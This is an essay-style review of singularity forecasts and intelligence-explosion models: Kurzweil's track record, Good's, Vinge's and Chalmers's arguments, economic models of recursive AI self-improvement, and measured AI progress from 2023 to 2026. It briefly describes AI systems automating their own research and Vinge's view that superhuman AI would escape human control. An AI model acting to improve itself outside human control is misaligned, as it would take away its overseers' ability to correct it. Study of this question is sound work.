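Quiggin's subtitle for the October version puts superhuman AI twenty years away, like fusion power. That is too sweeping after AI's results in mathematics this year. In November he reposted the review as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a more careful introduction. He now thought AI was somewhat less likely to take over the economy than to transform coding and mathematics while leaving many other fields largely unaffected, but that nobody could be sure. His 2005 argument allows for both outcomes, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

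### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. His often-quoted success rate of 86% combines the first two groups.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the same book's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated roughly half as true or weakly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with about a hundred predictions for 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half as false, the lowest rating. The judges had no stake in the result, though they were amateurs and sometimes disagreed. The decline is at odds with Kurzweil's claim that his method worked best over long periods, where other people forget about exponential growth.

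Loose wording accounts for part of the difference between Kurzweil's score and theirs. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil wrote that "by 2009, computers will disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. This was wrong if taken literally, but right if taken to mean that small processors would spread into phones, cars and clothes. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* objects that the generous reading makes such forecasts insipid, since many of the devices were already popular by 2005.

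Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate for computers and networks. In his first book he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. His predictions about the human body were much less accurate. He expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, but the world average that year was about 73. At a conference in 2003 James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years. Highly effective weight-loss drugs came into wide use in the early 2020s, later than Kurzweil predicted but well within Watson's fifty years, though they work by reducing appetite.

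### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

Kurzweil has kept both dates for two decades. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, notes that his 2024 book repeats them, and she thinks they reflect a belief in progress more than a projection from data. A fixed date is at least easier to test than one that keeps being pushed back, and the first is now three years away.

The standard for success in 2029 is less clear. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted machines that pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a much harder version of the test, with hours of questioning, by the end of 2029. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace*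 (2025) quotes an even more demanding prediction from him, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which, taken literally, includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

The forecast looks far stronger for intellectual work than it did in 2005. Sarosiek objected that language models lack common sense, but Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how quickly they went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. However, University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) points out that AI cannot yet learn "on the run", as a new employee does. It is now reasonable to expect human-level performance across most desk work by the end of 2029, though AI is much less likely to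 match people at everything.

If Kurzweil turns out to be right, it will be partly by a different route from the one he predicted. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's speed first, and thought the most promising way to write the software was to scan the brain in detail and copy its methods. Developers instead trained large networks on text, using huge, expensive clusters of chips. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, much faster than prices were falling, because companies kept spending more. Kurzweil's law had included this feedback, in which success attracts more investment. In 2001 he also predicted that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then read all of the world's literature, which is close to how language models learn.

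Kurzweil's 2045 date is for the singularity, by which he means a merger in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by joining their brains to machines. As Marcus pointed out in July 2026, this has not happened, despite executives' claims that the singularity has already arrived. The nearest thing to it is the small number of patients who have electrodes implanted in their brains, mostly to restore movement or speech.

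Two of Kurzweil's predictions can be checked in 2030, well before 2045. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be able to scan the brain from inside by then, and his 2024 book says that diligent people will be gaining at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. Nothing in medicine today is close to either. If these advances haven't arrived by 2030, his prediction for 2045 will depend on AI inventing in fifteen years what he expected people to have already begun using.

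## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and its mathematics

To invent in fifteen years what Kurzweil expected people to have invented already, AI will have to invent much faster than people do. The best-known argument that machines could do this is older than Kurzweil's law and does not depend on any trend. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, published it in 1965. Philosophers have since tried to fill a gap in it, and economists have turned it into equations whose terms people can try to measure.

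### A missing step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. Most of his paper is about how the brain represents meaning and memory, because he thought designers would have to understand this first. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human being at every intellectual activity.
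2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good inferred that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile" enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on it.

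The third step follows fairly well from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, yet none ever reaches 120. This is the first of Condorcet's two kinds of indefinite progress, a rise that continues forever towards a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short. Feedback alone is not enough to cause an explosion either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips already power the tools engineers use to design chips.

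### Vinge's thirty years

In 1993 Vernor Vinge added a timeline to Good's argument, predicting superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2030 at the latest. He also disagreed with Good about control. He thought such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge expected such rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by whether the animals that have it live or die. People can imagine the consequences of an idea and reject it without trying it, so they solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that did this even faster would be a comparable advance over people. He saw four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement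 of the brain. The first three depend on better hardware.

Vinge also wrote that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s if he was wrong and machines could not take over design work, because people alone could not keep improving it. Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially. This only weakly supports his mechanism, because chipmakers also kept hiring more researchers.

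### Chalmers's repair

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers tried to supply the missing step. He distinguished human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop intervenes, human-level AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, a much looser timetable than Vinge's.

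Chalmers gave a separate reason for each stage. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Going beyond the human level requires what he called an extendible method, one that people can push further to get a more intelligent system. Training a machine to learn is extendible, because people can improve the learning method or run it for longer. Copying a human brain is not obviously extendible, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original.

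The last stage relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% better can design a successor that is 10% better again, the gains compound and the ceiling of 120 disappears. In support, Chalmers argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. However, that example is a single large gain in a field that hardly anyone had explored. The thesis holds only if gains keep their size over many generations, even as the easy discoveries run out.

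### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the thesis, which he took to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he thought the evidence was against it. Good ideas get harder to find, and a process stalls when one essential part fails to improve with the rest. Chips are approaching physical limits, and exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

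That last objection depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so a program whose rating rises linearly multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor each year. Its progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

Physical limits exist but may be a long way off. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single leading AI chip, so physics allows human-level thought at a small fraction of the energy that data centres use. A defender of Good can also make a weaker claim than Thorstad's definition requires. Ord notes that if AI made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even though the shape of the curve had not changed.

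Thorstad's points about ideas and bottlenecks are harder to answer in general terms, because whether they stop an explosion depends on how fast research gets harder and how fast AI adds to the supply of researchers.

### What r measures

Models of an intelligence explosion usually start from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, which also describes the growth of populations and economies. Ideally A would stand for the intelligence of AI systems, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Many recent models therefore use algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train an AI system to a given standard. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which amounts to a 700-fold rise in A on that measure.

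Ord calls growth of this kind a "labour explosion", because greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers without making any of them cleverer. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r − 1). Suppose A is growing by 10% a year. Once it has doubled, its growth rate will be about 7% if r is 0.5, still 10% if r is 1, and 20% if r is 2. When r is between 0 and 1, percentage growth slows, although A still gains more each year than the year before. An r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's population curve.

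### Harder ideas and more researchers

To find r, economists often begin with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because β is positive, steady progress requires more and more researchers.

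Nicholas Bloom and three coauthors found this pattern across many fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They calculated that research effort across the American economy must double about every thirteen years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

AI can offset this because better AI also means more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles along with A. Ord shows that the equation then reduces to the simple form, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

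For example, let β be 0.5. With a fixed staff, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 29%. If the number of AI researchers doubles too and λ is 0.7, the growth rate rises by about 15% instead. If λ is only 0.4, it falls by about 7%, and the feedback loop gradually weakens. A modest difference in how well researchers work in parallel can therefore determine whether growth accelerates or slows.

The ratio λ/β, often called the return to research, is easier to estimate than either number. If research effort grows steadily, the ratio is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort, and the loop accelerates when it is above 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. The return was therefore around 5, so the chip figures support sceptics less than they first appear to. For the economy as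 a whole, the return was about a third, since income per person rises by roughly a third of a doubling in thirteen years. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the economy-wide increase in difficulty was too fast for such a loop to work.

AI software lies between these two cases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The margins of error for most of these estimates include 1, so it is not yet clear whether the software loop would accelerate.

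### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In Solomonoff's 1985 example of an accelerating loop, AI researchers speed up their own chips. The first doubling takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. But if making and installing new chips takes at least three months, no doubling can be shorter than that.

| Year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed with a doubling every two years |
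|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | – | 537 million | 32 |

The floor has no effect for the first three years and nine months. After that, growth is only exponential and speed never becomes infinite, but it still rises 16-fold every year. Speed passes a million times its starting value after seven years and nine months. Without the floor, it would have done so two minutes before the end of year four.

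Growth depends heavily on the floor, the shortest time a doubling can take. With a floor of one year, speed in year ten is 512 times its starting value, compared with 537 million times for a floor of three months. Critics of the idea therefore have to show that the floor is high.

### Ord's theorem

Ord generalizes this point in his August 2026 paper. He treats self-improvement as a series of separate rounds, because a new system has to exist before it can help build the next one. The generation time is the length of one round. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one.

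The generation time must therefore shrink to zero, fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though so slowly that a million rounds take only about 14 years. Only finitely many rounds are over by any given date, so A stays finite no matter how much each round adds. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, all the infinitely many rounds are over in less than 20 months, and A goes to infinity even if each round adds only one unit.

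Growth faster than exponential requires much less than growth to infinity in a finite time. If every round takes exactly one year and adds A² to A, the stepwise version of r = 2, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. Its percentage growth rises every year, but A is always finite. In the smooth equation with the same numbers, A would reach infinity at the end of the first year, because each tiny improvement immediately speeds up further growth. In Ord's version, an improvement has no effect on growth until the next round.

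A smooth equation can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Growth at a rate proportional to A × log A gives the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred, in which A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, with the number of zeros doubling at regular intervals. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows. This is a narrow case among smooth equations, since even growth proportional to A^1.001 reaches infinity in finite time. Once Ord accounts for how long each round takes, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite becomes the normal result.

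The minimum length of a round depends on what AI is improving. Rewriting the software around a model can take AI seconds, but developing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology would take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, settle into a very fast exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off.

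The theorem also implies that an explosion is hard to recognise from data. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the approach to a singularity, but A would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity.

### When the loop sustains itself

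An accelerating loop could transform AI without heading for infinity, so Cunningham and colleagues study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stop growing. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

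They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about four and a half points to the index. They take the return to research to be 1, so research effort has to double before efficiency can double again. To sustain the loop, those four and a half points must therefore double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% per point, which is too little, although they think it is rising.

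Tadepalli doubts that a single quantity can describe research labour. If it could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. He separates efficiency, the work AI gets from each unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In his model, both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

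Tadepalli's central estimates for the two returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so it is the more likely obstacle. This result is firmer, but it still depends on how he estimated capability. He assumed that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which ignores short tasks that require unusual judgement.

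*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider loop, in which AI also helps to improve other technologies and the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. Their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating chip research has a much larger effect than automating the production of final goods, because returns to research have been diminishing more slowly for chips than elsewhere.

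In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Ord's theorem casts doubt on calling this a singularity, because rounds of investment and research in a real economy could not shrink to zero length. Growth could still become extremely fast before the simulation stopped describing the world.

### Labour, computing power and data

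The 13% threshold also assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work without limit. If it cannot, the tasks left to humans would hold back research. In Tadepalli's model, with his central estimate of how easily some tasks can substitute for others, AI that did half of all research tasks instantly and at no cost would raise research output at most about sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If no task could substitute for another, the limits would be only twofold and tenfold.

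The ceiling rises as AI takes on more tasks, so how fast automation proceeds matters as much as how far it has gone. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This is a fair answer to Thorstad, who was right that one slow part can hold up the whole process. But it works only if AI keeps taking over the slow parts, because a few tasks that it could never do would eventually set a fixed limit.

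Computing power may be a harder constraint, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments are essential, a million AI researchers who share the same chips will spend most of their time waiting. Studies of how far extra thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves experimental computing out of his model, and his 49% might have been considerably lower if he had included it.

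Progress in algorithms may have depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli reports a study that traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training accounted for a factor of about 2,700, which leaves only a 2.6-fold gain that would have helped models of any size. If future ideas are similar, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will progress much more slowly than the historical record suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people looked for ideas suited to large models because they expected to have more chips each year. AI researchers who didn't expect more chips might look for different ideas.

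Data could limit AI progress more in some fields than in others. Developers can filter the text they train on only once, but AI may be able to generate new practice problems, at least where a computer can check the answers. Software and mathematics meet that condition much better than business strategy does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in such narrow skills than across everything people do. AI could then become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at most other work.

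Even within AI development, the gains may be uneven. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces the cost of that stage to zero, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and while it lasts, it could look very much like the beginning of an explosion.

Some of these limits would be weaker for the industry than for any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share their improvements, the whole research community can become self-amplifying even if none of its members would be on its own. Chips and factories can also become part of the loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback would sustain acceleration by itself at about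 50%, compared with 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods and 80% for building more chip factories. These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the loops most likely to keep accelerating also have the longest generation times.

A software explosion could be large even if it ended early. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimated a 60% chance that it would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. The outcome depends on the return to research, how much full automation speeds up research at the start, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency. Nobody knows how distant those limits are. If algorithms could become only ten times more efficient, the explosion would end after little more than three doublings of efficiency.

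## Measured progress in AI from 2023 to 2026

By 2026, developers had released enough AI models for researchers to check whether progress was speeding up. On most measures it was, and it seems to have sped up twice. In 2024 developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, and scores on tests of programming and mathematics rose faster. In 2026 the basic language models beneath these systems also began to improve much faster. Only the second speed-up came when AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, so it is the better candidate for the loop that Good described, though its cause is still in dispute.

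### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough public test of the 2024 speed-up. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a human programmer would need. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

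Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola like the one von Foerster's group fitted to population. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. For its own index, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, compared the curve's predictions with the scores from the next six months, then added one more AI model and repeated the test.

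On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted progress less accurately than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply.

Two straight lines fit a change of method, after which progress is faster but steady. Kurzweil would expect this pattern when one S-curve replaces another, whereas a self-improvement loop should keep accelerating. The first reasoning models were also too weak to do much AI research, so AI can hardly have caused this speed-up. The hyperbola was not the best predictor, but Epoch could not determine a growth rate because several other accelerating curves also predicted well. As Ord warns, a limited stretch of data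 cannot settle the matter.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because developers had not trained their models for such tight conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models and could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever leads a model to a correct result. Epoch therefore warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

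Scores since then have exceeded the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best model of November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154 on the index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 168 by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The six-point gap above the trend is noticeable, although the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from about 152 to 158.

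### Trouble with the scales

Growth in METR's time horizon seems to have accelerated even more. The horizon used to double every seven months, or grow a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR revised its tests, the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But the best models are now nearly too capable for the test to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability.

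A more basic objection is that equal steps on a capability scale may not represent equal gains in ability. In Epoch's index of mathematics tests, a model's chance of answering a standard question correctly depends on how far its ability exceeds the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of one unit, and 88% with a gap of two. Nothing guarantees that the second unit represents as much extra mathematical ability as the first. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* uses this example to argue that Epoch's index and METR's time horizon may share a distortion, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks.

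Thorstad faced the same difficulty with chess ratings, and it has no complete answer. A speed-up "of two to three times" applies to one scale. A measure without exam questions would help, and OpenAI published one in November.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and suggested that companies use it in setting limits on development. Log-perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

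OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own computer code, which it held back from training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics in 2026 scored about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

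METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that, across 13 models, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and about eleven months at the new one.

Under the standard scaling laws of AI, a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls toward a floor set by the part of the text that nobody could predict. The gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage each time developers multiply the computing power by a given factor. If computing power grows at a constant percentage rate, the yearly fall in loss should therefore get smaller.

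The new rate of improvement is seven times the earlier average, but that average includes a long standstill. Nearly all the earlier improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then hardly moved for almost three years, until GPT-5.3. The new rate is about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

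Scores that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December in reply to Pachocki show that OpenAI's models improved greatly during that standstill. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the scores, which are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
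| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores well below both reasoning models. Anyone who tracked only the loss would have missed the speed-up of 2024, and Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of the measure.

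Another weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the removable error if the floor is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. That makes it more surprising that the fall is speeding up, but it cannot do so for long. At 0.156 a year, the loss would reach zero in about five years, and the floor is above zero.

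### Why the loss fell faster

Ord worried that the bend in the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. The test set could also favour newer models if their training data resembled OpenAI's code more closely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the figures understate the progress made around 2024 and exaggerate the standstill. The tokenizer change would not explain a fall that began two years later.

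Results from other companies also make an artefact less likely. Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own measurements show a sharp drop in loss for an unreleased model of November 2026. For the result to be an artefact, two laboratories with separate data would have had to make the same kind of mistake in the same year.

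In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributed the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation", which suggests that a self-improvement loop was not the main cause. Research projects can take years to produce results, and a new data centre is useless until it is finished. If several such projects are completed in time for the same generation of models, the curve bends suddenly even though the effort behind it grew gradually.

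Pachocki added that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. He thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He too therefore expects some kind of loop, but with most of its effect still to come. He did not divide the credit for progress among ideas, AI assistance and computing power, which would be hard to do because an engineer may use an AI assistant to try an old idea on a new cluster of chips.

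If a backlog of human ideas and new chips caused the faster fall, the fall should slow again once they run out. If AI caused it, each better model should help find the next improvement, and the fall should continue until it nears the floor. Less than a year of data since the bend is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has attributed more of the progress at Anthropic to AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November, draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and on about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

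A few months earlier, Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's breakthrough model of spring 2026, was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large rise in training compute. METR, which had access to the figures, was later confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. It judged that by October 2026 most of the acceleration was probably due to AI, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

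The result depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also said it might be overstating the change. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than the records suggest. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

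Staff impressions are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain. If staff really did 12 times as much work, and their work had been the only limit on research, progress should have sped up far more than twofold. Either the staff are overestimating, or most of their extra work is held up by unfinished experiments or harder problems.

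METR has also directly tested how well AI models do AI research, with less impressive results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model the fastest, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve a version from March 2026. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR roughly estimates that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

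These findings are compatible. Dozens of earlier rounds of improvement had already used up the speedrun's easy gains, and the models worked alone. METR learned that AI at Anthropic mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and the company's internal models are newer than those in the speedrun. But an intelligence explosion of Good's kind requires machines that can do the research by themselves, which is the ability the speedrun measures.

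### Better algorithms or more chips

How far AI can speed up its own progress depends on whether progress comes from better algorithms or from more chips, which take much longer to produce. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have produced most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that public estimates of this number had usually been too high.

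By a rough calculation, better algorithms could account for nearly 80% of the combined gain from algorithms and computing power between GPT-4 and the 2026 Claude models. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much. At the four- to fivefold annual growth Epoch had estimated for leading models, training runs would have reached about a hundred times GPT-4's size or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year, which compounds to more than 300-fold between GPT-4 and the middle of 2026. The 80% figure compares this 300-fold gain with a fivefold gain from computing power on a logarithmic scale. It is only indicative, because the calculation compares models from different companies and leaves out the computing used for reinforcement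 learning experiments and for answering questions.

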